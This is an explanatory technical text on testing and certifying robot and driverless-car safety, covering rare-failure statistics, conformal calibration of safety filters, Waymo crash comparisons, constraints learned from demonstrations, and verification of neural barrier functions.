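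The common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable when failures are rare. After a test with no failures, for example, it gives a range from zero to zero, however short the test was.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested five learned safety filters in 50 simulated overtaking manoeuvres each. The best filter had one violation, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.05% to 10.6% for its violation rate. The worst had 11, with an interval of about 12% to 36%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A combination of all five filters had two violations, with an interval of 0.5% to 13.7%. Fifty runs each are too few to tell whether the combination is better or worse than the best single filter.

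Tests on real robots are often even smaller. In *Layered Safety*, the predictive filter failed all ten of its trials. The confidence interval for its failure rate is 69% to 100%, so it could conceivably succeed almost a third of the time. The test plan in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls for 20 to 30 emergency stops per scenario. If all 30 succeeded, the zero-failure rule would only support a claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

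Comparing two control policies on hardware takes even more runs. If one policy succeeds 95% of the time and the other 90%, testers need about 435 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also mix the runs of the two policies in random order, because a robot's battery, joints and surroundings change over a day of testing. Anyone who judges success shouldn't know which policy is running.

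### Conformal calibration

The rules so far apply to a finished system. Conformal calibration uses test data to set a threshold inside the system, such as the score at which a safety filter refuses a command. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe the procedure for a filter that rates each command with a learned danger score:

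1. The developers finish training the network that produces the score.
2. They collect n examples of unsafe commands that they did not use in training, and the network scores each one.
3. They choose a miss rate δ, the acceptable probability of letting an unsafe command through. They rank the n scores from lowest to highest, multiply δ by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number k. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold.
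4. The filter refuses every command that scores at or above the threshold. A new unsafe command then gets through with probability at most δ.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The new command's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The command gets through only if its score is among the k lowest, and the probability of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

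A poor network gives the same guarantee as a good one, but its filter typically refuses more safe commands.

Since k must be at least 1, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 examples. For a miss rate of 2%, that is 49. Suppose the lowest danger score among 49 unsafe commands to the cart is 0.31. The filter then blocks every command that scores 0.31 or more. A new unsafe command gets through only if it scores lower than all 49, and the chance that it is the lowest of 50 is 2%.

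However, this 2% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. They have only one set, and its threshold may be too high. The actual miss rate exceeds 5% if none of the 49 examples comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of unsafe commands. Each example has a 95% chance of falling outside that group, so the probability that all 49 do is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%. By the same calculation, the probability that the miss rate exceeds the nominal 2% is 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37%.

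This spread narrows around the chosen level as the number of calibration examples grows. Tabbara and colleagues give the general formula, a Beta distribution for the share of new cases that the guarantee covers with a fixed calibration set. With 999 examples and a target miss rate of 2%, the chance that the actual miss rate exceeds 3% is about 2%.

Developers can also require 95% confidence that the threshold set from their particular examples keeps the miss rate below 2%. If they use the lowest score as the threshold, they need 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives 149 examples, as in the zero-failure rule. With the same 149 examples, ordinary conformal calibration would use the third-lowest score, because 2% of 150 is 3, but this limits the miss rate to 2% only on average. Using the lowest score is stricter and causes more false refusals.

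A single threshold can also hide large differences between groups. *CHOIR* (2026), which applies conformal methods to road crash records, points out that mild crashes largely determine a pooled threshold because they make up almost all of the records. Severe crashes happen in different places. In its data, 57% of fatal crashes were rural, compared with 26% of crashes without injuries.

For the cart, suppose 90% of unsafe commands occur in quiet aisles and 10% in busy ones. A filter that misses 1% of the unsafe commands in quiet aisles and 11% of those in busy aisles misses 2% overall. The developers can calibrate the filter separately for each group, but they then need at least 49 unsafe examples from the busy aisles alone.

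### When the numbers don't apply

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, or at least exchangeable. Suppose the cart makes 100 trips a day for 30 days, and its failures depend mainly on whether the floor is wet that day. The test is then closer to 30 observations than to 3,000, and 30 clean days only support a claim that fewer than 9.5% of days are bad. Calibration data have the same problem, since 49 video frames from one near-collision are not 49 independent examples. For this reason, Tabbara and colleagues sampled only one state from each simulated run for their calibration set.

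Test data becomes a less reliable guide to later use when conditions change, and the filter itself can change them. Tabbara and colleagues collected data with one switching threshold and used it to choose another. With the more cautious threshold, the backup controller took over earlier, in situations it had little training for. They suspect that this is partly why greater caution didn't steadily reduce the violation rate in their tests. A variant called adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the threshold as the machine runs, but Mootz and colleagues note that it bounds a long-run average, not the risk for the next command.

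Repeating a test until it succeeds also invalidates the confidence level. A cart that fails in one trip in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trip test. If its developers make a cosmetic change after each failed test and try again, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 40%. They can avoid this by counting every trip, including those from failed tests, or by planning for the repeats. Running each of ten attempts at 99.5% confidence keeps the total risk of a false pass below 5%, but each attempt then needs about 5,300 trips without a failure. A real repair is different because the earlier results, both failures and successes, may no longer apply.

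Simulation makes millions of test runs practical, but they only measure the failure rate in the simulator. Finding failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out requires trips on real floors. If one real trip in 200 crosses a wet patch and the simulator has no wet patches, the real failure rate could be as high as 0.5% even after a million simulated trips without a failure.

People also mistake the error rate per decision for the error rate per run. The guarantee from Mootz and colleagues covers a single step. If a trip contains 50 unsafe commands and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, at least one will get through in 64% of such trips.

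Tabbara and colleagues therefore added a second stage that tests the whole system. They start the finished controller from randomly chosen states, let each run finish and count the runs that enter the failure set. If none do, their formula gives the same answer as the zero-failure rule, so a limit of one bad run in 1,000 again requires about 3,000 clean runs.

### Testing for rare failures

When failures are very rare, nearly all ordinary test runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in simulation and then corrects for it mathematically. If testers draw runs from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p, they estimate the failure rate as

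(1/N) Σ Iᵢ × p(run i)/q(run i),

where N is the number of runs and Iᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone steps out right in front of the cart in one trip in 10,000, and the cart hits them in a tenth of those trips. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so testers would need about ten million ordinary trips to see 100 collisions. If they make someone step out in half of all simulated trips, they need only about 2,000 trips. Each collision then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. The total is 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 failures in 2,000 trips, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

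The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If people really step out in one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The method can also miss failures that the testers didn't make more common. A single collision in a trip where nobody stepped out would count as about two failures and raise the estimate a hundredfold, but 2,000 trips may well include no such collision.

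Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A search algorithm, often based on reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances in a simulation step by step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. Suppose the cart can hit someone who turns back unexpectedly, which happens in one trip in 1,000, or someone who sprints at it just as a brake fails, which happens in one trip in a billion. An ordinary falsification search might return either case, while adaptive stress testing favours the first. Engineers learn which failure to fix first, but they don't get an overall failure rate.

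Testers can also take rare events from records. The driverless taxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to meet as many deadly situations on the road. But the experiment includes only crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal failures that occur only in the software, and its percentages are not a fatality rate.

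### Driverless fleets

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

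Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% at 95% confidence requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of Kalra and Paddock's study. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough before people started to use them.

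Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the distance in the zero-failure calculation. But that calculation requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. Instead, it counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries.

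For that combined category, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about three crashes, compared with 58 under the human benchmark. An exact interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The benchmark covers human driving on surface streets in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

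The latest independent comparison covers fewer miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Excluding motorways, Waymo drove about 50 million miles and the humans about 222 billion. A ratio of 1 in the table means that both had the same crash rate.

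| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious enough to report to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
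| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | not given |

Strong evidence shows that Waymo had fewer crashes than human drivers, both overall and with injuries. The cyclist data are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about 60% lower than that of human drivers to almost four times as high. The absence of fatal crashes is very little evidence of safety, since human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have none a third of the time. More data on humans would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

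These intervals account only for chance, but the study also relied on judgement. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which biases the comparison against Waymo. But nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo replies that its cars were also in 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and airbags in its cars go off whether or not anyone is inside.

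The mileage, reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also comes from the company. US law doesn't require driverless car companies to publish how far they drive, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any company except Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their frequency. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

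Even a good crash rate describes only the software that drove the miles it is based on. Waymo combines all its past software releases in one figure because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes to estimate a rate for each. A new release has no miles of its own, so Waymo uses other tests to decide whether to deploy it and sets them out in a written safety case.

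## Constraints inferred from demonstrations and human labels

Counting safety violations requires defining them. A crash is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for some other harms. To keep an off-road vehicle from tipping over, an engineer would have to specify which combinations of slope, soil, speed and steering are dangerous. An experienced driver may judge this well without being able to write it down. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) mentions surgical robots that must handle soft tissue gently, and drones whose speed bothers some people more than others. Owners also forget to state rules that seem obvious. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should make toast without breaking the plates.

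Researchers therefore try to infer such limits by recording an expert doing the job safely, or by asking someone to watch the robot and say when it does something unsafe.

### Inverse constraint learning

Inverse constraint learning starts from expert demonstrations and a known reward for the task, such as a short travel time. If the expert passes up a higher reward, the method assumes that a constraint prevented the expert from earning it. An early version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), sampled trajectories presumed unsafe and solved for a forbidden region consistent with both those trajectories and the safe demonstrations.

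Kim and colleagues use an alternating procedure that also works with neural networks:

1. Start with a first guess at the constraint, for example one that forbids nothing.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
3. Find where this policy goes and the expert doesn't, and change the constraint to forbid those places.
4. Train a new policy under the new constraint, and repeat.

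Suppose the warehouse cart's fastest route crosses the packing area, and the workers who drive it always go around. The first policy cuts through the packing area, so the algorithm forbids entering that area. The next policy takes a shortcut under a low beam that the workers also avoid, and the algorithm forbids that shortcut too. The third policy follows the workers' route.

The procedure solves an optimisation problem with two levels. Let J(π, g) be the expected total of a quantity g over a run of policy π. For each task k, rₖ is the reward and πₖᴱ is the expert's policy. The inner level trains the policies under the current constraint ĉ, and the outer level chooses the next constraint:

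inner: πₖ = argmax over π of J(π, rₖ), subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ

outer: ĉ = argmax over c of Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)].

The outer level finds the cost function that makes the trained policies' cost exceed the experts' by as much as possible. Suppose a policy spends 8 steps in the packing area and 20 in the main aisle, while the workers spend 0 and 25. A cost of 1 per step gives a difference of 8 if it is placed on the packing area and −5 if it is placed on the main aisle, so the algorithm places it on the packing area. In practice, the algorithm compares the experts with all the policies trained so far, so that the constraint doesn't swing back and forth between rounds.

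For a single task, Kim and colleagues set δ to the expert's own cost. They prove that if the true constraint is among the candidates, then after enough rounds one of the learned constraints produces a policy that achieves at least the expert's reward and incurs at most slightly more of the true cost than the expert does. The proof ignores errors from having a limited number of demonstrations. The result is also an expected-cost constraint, with the expert's average cost as the standard, so if the workers brush against someone in one trip in a hundred, the trained policy may do the same.

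### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Suppose none of the workers ever drives into a certain dead-end aisle. The floor there may be too weak for the cart, or there may be nothing to fetch, and the recordings look the same in both cases. Knowing the reward doesn't help distinguish them, because a detour into the aisle would have wasted time even if the floor were sound. Crossing the packing area would have saved time, so the workers' avoidance of it suggests a constraint.

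Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it isn't clear how to choose between them. This is the identification problem. Many algorithms forbid far too much. Training often includes a bonus for random behaviour, and a sufficiently random policy occasionally visits every state it can reach. Training then favours forbidding everything the expert didn't do, in which case the cart could never deliver to a new shelf.

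As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations of many tasks that share one constraint. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the algorithm had to infer the walls from expert runs to ten different goals. With data from a single goal, it inferred walls that don't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and merging them also failed. When the algorithm fit one constraint to all ten sets of runs, it approximately recovered the walls.

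Recovering a constraint exactly takes much more data. Their proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and command, each of which must give up reward because of the constraint. A floor divided into 100 squares, with four possible moves from each, would need 400 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this too strong a goal. They instead guarantee that, with enough sample tasks, safety will be close to the expert's on average over new tasks of the same kind. A constraint learned from shelf deliveries may therefore work well enough for other shelf deliveries but be wrong about the edge of the loading dock.

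*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes how methods that rate a route by multiplying the estimated safety of its steps can be too cautious or too permissive. A single unfamiliar step can rule out the whole route, but a high enough reward can outweigh several steps that are only about 50% likely to be safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm rates steps individually and discourages the policy from valuing an undemonstrated step more highly than the closest demonstrated one. This is a reasonable way to handle unknown states, but it can't identify which of them are dangerous.

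### The learned boundary depends on the expert's machine

Qadri and colleagues prove that even in the ideal case, with perfect data, inverse constraint learning recovers the unsafe set of the machine the expert was using rather than the failure set.

The first part of the proof shows that demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the unsafe set, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. An expert who never fails never enters the unsafe set, and an expert who stays out of the unsafe set never fails, because it contains the failure set. The best policy is therefore the same whether the rule forbids failure or the whole unsafe set. For example, workers who never hit anyone with the cart are also never 0.8 m from a person while moving at 2 m/s, because they couldn't stop in time.

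The second part examines one round of the algorithm. The first policy has no constraint and behaves randomly enough to visit every state sometimes. The algorithm then trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's, and the ideal classifier gives each state s the score

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is the share of time spent in that state. A state where the policy spends 2% of its time and the expert 1% scores log 2, or about 0.7. A state the expert never visits scores infinity. If the expert visits every state outside the unsafe set, the states with infinite scores are exactly the unsafe set.

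The proof assumes an exact classifier and an expert who behaves randomly enough to cover the whole safe set. With several tasks, the demonstrations only have to cover it together. Real drivers cover less of the safe set. If they always stay 3 m away from people, the algorithm will learn a boundary at 3 m, even if the brakes are good enough to make a closer approach safe.

The proof also assumes that a machine in the unsafe set will always fail. But the unsafe set is defined for the worst disturbance, which doesn't always occur. A worker might drive too close to someone who happens to step aside, and the recording would count as a safe demonstration. Enough recordings like this would make the learned unsafe set too small.

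Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, and the sluggish car's limit was 0.7 for both. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from the obstacle against the disturbance, while the sluggish one could reverse at only 0.1.

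For each car, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm for five rounds and compared the learned constraint with an unsafe set they computed on a grid using the reachability method described earlier. The learned region was close to the obstacle itself for the agile car, but it was larger for the sluggish car and resembled that car's unsafe set. They averaged accuracy over three random seeds and attributed the remaining errors to thin coverage in some places. The experiment supports the theorem for a system with three state variables, but 200 demonstrations would cover far less of a humanoid's possible states.

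Demonstrations can supply an unsafe set without anyone defining failure. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a neural barrier function on the labels. In four simulated systems, this function performed about as well as one trained with correct labels. Yang and Sibai warn that the learned safe set will be too small if the expert avoids safe states for reasons other than safety.

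### Moving a learned limit to another robot

Because the unsafe set depends on the dynamics, a learned boundary reflects the braking and steering of the robot it was learned on. For example, again assuming no reaction delay, an agile cart that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, while a sluggish cart that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m.

If the workers demonstrate on the sluggish cart, the learned boundary restricts the agile cart more than safety requires. At 1 m from a person, the agile cart could safely drive at 2 m/s, but the boundary limits it to 1.4 m/s. In a tight space, the forbidden region might block every route to the goal, and Qadri and colleagues note that the planning problem then has no solution.

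If the workers demonstrate on the agile cart, whether the sluggish one brakes early enough depends on how its controller uses the boundary. Qadri and colleagues analyse controllers that choose a policy for the whole run. Such a controller predicts that the sluggish cart will cross the boundary later unless it brakes now, so it correctly starts braking at 2 m. This requires the controller's model to include how weak the sluggish cart's brakes are.

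A step-by-step test that checks only the present state accepts the sluggish cart at 2 m/s until the gap is 1 m. The cart then brakes as hard as it can and hits the person at 1.4 m/s. A safety filter can treat the unsafe side of a boundary from a more agile machine as a failure set and compute the sluggish cart's unsafe set from it, but it must not use that boundary as the limit of the cart's own safe set.

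Qadri and colleagues also conclude that a boundary learned on a moderately agile machine would make a sluggish machine too cautious. Their own assumptions seem to rule this out for whole-run planning. They assume that the sluggish machine's unsafe set contains the moderately agile machine's. A sluggish machine that stays out of its own unsafe set therefore also stays out of the moderately agile machine's, so the learned boundary adds no further restriction.

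To recover the failure set itself, they suggest for future work collecting demonstrations on several machines and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For carts that brake at 1, 2 and 4 m/s², the boundaries at a speed of 2 m/s are 2 m, 1 m and 0.5 m from contact. The combined boundary is the closest of these, so it still forbids states up to 0.5 m from contact.

### Getting more from safe demonstrations

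Several recent methods get more information from each demonstration by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal path must satisfy. The conditions give each point on the path a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which can be positive only where the path touches a limit. If a driver who prefers short paths swings wide around an apparently empty spot, the conditions can hold only if there is a limit at the bend.

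A demonstrated path that touches no limits gives little information about where they are. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) therefore presents an algorithm that chooses which demonstrations to collect. It finds the point on the estimated boundary where the estimate is least certain, then selects a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should follow the boundary there. In a simulated quadcopter task, this method classified 99.19% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.23% when the starts and goals were random.

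The quadcopter demonstrations were optimal paths calculated by computer. A human demonstrator would be less consistent and would also be taking a risk, because the algorithm requests demonstrations that start near the suspected danger. Under the standard settings, it could request some starting points with an estimated chance of being safe as low as 30%.

The alternating procedure has a different safety problem, because its early policies explore with a wrong constraint or none. This is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous on a real slope. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a model of the machine's dynamics on the safe demonstrations alone. The method then takes short pieces of the demonstrations, changes the commands at random, and simulates the result in the model. If a changed version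 earns more reward than the original, counting estimated future reward, the method treats it as a violation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated mazes. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71. An earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe policies reached 0.43. Robots that planned with the new method's maps spent 4% to 9% of their time steps in forbidden places, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Even with the true map, the robot spent up to 6% of its time steps there because it cut corners. The method needs a known reward, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its simulated violations depend on the learned model's accuracy away from the demonstrations.

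*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns limits from video with depth information. The software tracks a few points on each object and fits limits on distances and angles, such as how far a cup must stay from an obstacle and how much it may tilt. An engineer can read and correct these limits, which is hard to do with a neural network.

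| Task | Error in the learned clearance | Simulated runs that avoided the obstacle | Real runs that avoided the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car driving around an obstacle | 1.1 cm simulated, 2.1 cm real | 100% of 1,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Robot arm carrying a cup | 3.0 cm simulated, 4.5 cm real | 100% of 1,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Two arms pulling a rope past an obstacle | 3.2 cm simulated, 2.9 cm real | 92% of 100 | 6 of 6 |

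By the zero-failure rule, five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The planner enforces the learned distance as a hard constraint and adds a margin for errors in its model of how the objects move. In the rope task, the researchers also showed how to add a margin for errors in the learned distance. This second margin raised the required clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 cm, although some of the numbers used to calculate it were illustrative rather than measured.

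### Labels from someone who says stop

In Feldman and colleagues' method, a person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The software stores the last state of each stopped run as an error state and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of any error state. The method requires neither an optimal expert nor a known reward.

Conformal calibration sets r using the distance from each of the N error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. For a permitted miss rate ε, r is the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 25 error states and ε = 20%, r is the 21st smallest distance. The method reuses the error states for calibration, so it doesn't have to set any aside, but with 25 of them ε can't be lower than 1/26, or about 3.8%.

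The guarantee is that if a person would have stopped a run, the probability that the alarm never goes off during that run is at most ε. Like the conformal guarantee described earlier, this holds on average over the data sets the developers might have collected.

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had no information about where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of its flights. They used 25 crashes and ε = 10%. When the drone's planned path entered the alarm region, a backup controller steered it towards an earlier safe flight. The crash rate fell to 14% over 50 flights. The guarantee limits crashes without an alarm to 10% of the original 52%, or 5.2% of flights, but it doesn't cover failures of the backup controller after an alarm.

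In a simpler design, the drone's planner treated the alarm region as forbidden, but the drone still crashed in 32% of flights. The new crashes happened mostly at the corners of the obstacles, just outside the region. The 25 error states came from the original controller, so they no longer represented the drone's failures once the constraint changed its behaviour. The backup design has less of this problem because the drone flies as before until the alarm goes off.

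New conditions can also make the alarm miss more crashes. When the researchers collected error states from only one half of the room, the alarm missed many more crashes as flights from the other half became more common. When a quarter of the flights in the training data started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5%. Their theory implies that, with 25 error states, the miss rate could rise from 5% to as much as 23% if a tenth of the failures are of a new kind.

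The labeller's instructions determine what the robot learns. A person told to stop the run at contact marks the failure set, while a person told to stop it when a crash looks unavoidable marks roughly the unsafe set of that particular drone, plus their own safety margin. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) learns the failure set from labels on camera images and then computes the unsafe set from it, an approach covered in the next section.

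Labellers may also disagree. Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting an alarm region for each person and checking whether it covers the states where the others said stop. If it doesn't, the robot can avoid all the regions, which satisfies everyone but causes more false alarms.

### Specifying and testing a learned limit

A specification should record where a learned limit came from and where it applies. For the cart, it might read: "Inferred from 40 hours of driving by six trained workers in aisles 1 to 12, at up to 2 m/s, on a cart that brakes at 2 m/s² with loads of up to 200 kg. The cart must stay within the limit at every step." The braking figure identifies the machine to which the inferred unsafe set applies. The aisles, speeds and loads define the region the demonstrations cover. A neural network will still return an output outside that region, so the specification should also specify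 what the cart does there, such as slow down or stop.

Tests should count wrongly safe and wrongly unsafe states separately. If 200 of 10,000 test states are dangerous, a constraint that permits everything is 98% accurate even though it misses every dangerous state. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated walking robot had to stay at positions of −3 or above. When the form of the limit was known in advance, their method placed it at −2.05, while the earlier method placed it at −3.99. The errors are nearly the same size, but the first rules out some safe positions, while the second lets the robot walk almost a full unit into the forbidden zone.

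The zero-failure rule also applies to dangerous test states, so testers again need 149 independent examples, all rejected, to support a 2% limit on wrong acceptances. Safe demonstrations contain no dangerous states, so testers have to create them in a simulator or with a dummy in place of the person.

Testers should choose some of these states from outside the demonstrations. These states can include hazards that no worker went near, such as the edge of the loading dock, and harmless places that no worker had a reason to visit, such as the dead-end aisle if its floor is sound. Testers should also run the finished controller under the learned limit and examine where it goes, because training for reward pushes a policy towards any gap in the constraint, and a fixed set of test points may miss that gap.

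Every change to the robot's body or load calls for a new test, even if the software stays the same. If a heavier load weakens the cart's braking, the unsafe set grows but the learned boundary stays where it was. A step-by-step check that relies on that boundary would then make the cart brake too late.

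## Learned safety filters: how they are built, calibrated and checked

An engineer who can define the failure set may still be unable to compute the unsafe set, which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. Exact grid methods work only up to about six state variables, and there is no general method for finding a barrier function. A learned safety filter instead uses a neural network to estimate how far the machine is from the unsafe set, and blocks commands that would make the estimated distance too small. In some designs, the failure set is also learned, from labelled camera images.

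A learned safety filter applies its rule at every step, as a hard constraint does, but the rule is only as good as the network's estimate. If the network is small and the machine's equations are known, a computer can prove that the estimate is good enough. Otherwise, the evidence that it is good enough has to be statistical.

### Neural control barrier functions

A neural control barrier function is a network B(x) that takes the state as its input and outputs a single number, which the filter uses like the function h from the section on hard constraints. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train theirs in three steps:

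1. Software samples states at random and uses the engineer's formula to label each one as a failure or not.
2. The network learns to output positive numbers for the acceptable states and negative numbers for the failures. The failures with the highest outputs incur an extra penalty.
3. Training then adds a penalty for states in which even the best available command violates the barrier condition, Ḃ ≥ −αB. This should move the edge of the safe set back from the failure set, to where the machine can still turn away.

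Training tests the condition only at the sampled states, so the learned function can be wrong elsewhere. For the warehouse cart without its reaction delay, the correct function is the gap minus v²/4. Suppose a network has learned this function well except near 2 m/s, where its output is 0.3 m too high. At a gap of 0.8 m, the correct value is −0.2 m, but the network outputs 0.1 m. The filter then treats the cart as safe even though the cart can no longer stop in time.

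### What a proof about the network can show

To rule out such errors, a verifier has to prove that B is negative at every failure state and that every state with B ≥ 0 has an available command that satisfies the barrier condition. An SMT solver can search for counterexamples, but the search becomes very slow as the network grows.

Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact formulas with simpler, slightly pessimistic ones. They divide the state space into small regions (triangles if there are two state variables). In each region, their software calculates linear upper and lower bounds for the network's output, its slope and the machine's dynamics, and combines them into bounds for the barrier condition. A linear function on a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner, so the software only has to check the corners.

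The quantity Ḃ + αB must not be negative. If its lower bound over a region is 0.05, every state in the region passes. If its upper bound is −0.02 and the network counts the region as safe, the software has found a counterexample. If the bounds are −0.1 and 0.3, the result is inconclusive, so the software splits the region in two along its longest edge and checks each half.

The tests covered six small systems and ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. Four of the systems, including a model of a drone flying past an obstacle, have no control input. The other two are a control problem with two state variables and the cart-pole, a cart that carries a hinged pole and must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. The table compares the method with dReal, an SMT solver, on the same networks.

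| System | Neurons in each layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control input | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| No control input | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| No control input | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| No control input | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| Two-variable control problem | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
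| Cart-pole (four variables) | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

The method verified all six networks over their whole state space and was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two that dReal completed. The number of state variables remains a problem. The cart-pole has only two more variables than the other control problem and a slightly smaller network, but it needed over 600 times as many regions and took 36 minutes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, calculate tighter bounds on the network's slope, which should leave fewer inconclusive regions.

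A completed proof covers every state in the region, including those that training never sampled. However, it applies only to the equations, which in these examples contain no disturbances. It also doesn't show that the filter is useful. A network that outputs −1 everywhere passes both checks, because its safe set is empty and so no state in it can violate the condition. A certificate should therefore come with the size of the safe set.

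### Latent safety filters

Both facts are about states that an engineer can describe with a few numbers. A robot arm that carries an open cup has no sensor for the position of the coffee, and nobody has a practical formula for "about to spill". People can recognise a spill in a picture, though. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes a filter that starts from such pictures:

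1. The developers record the robot's camera images and commands and train a world model on them. One part, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent, z. Another part predicts the next latent from the present one and a command.
2. People label the images that show a failure. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to output negative numbers for those images and positive numbers for the rest.
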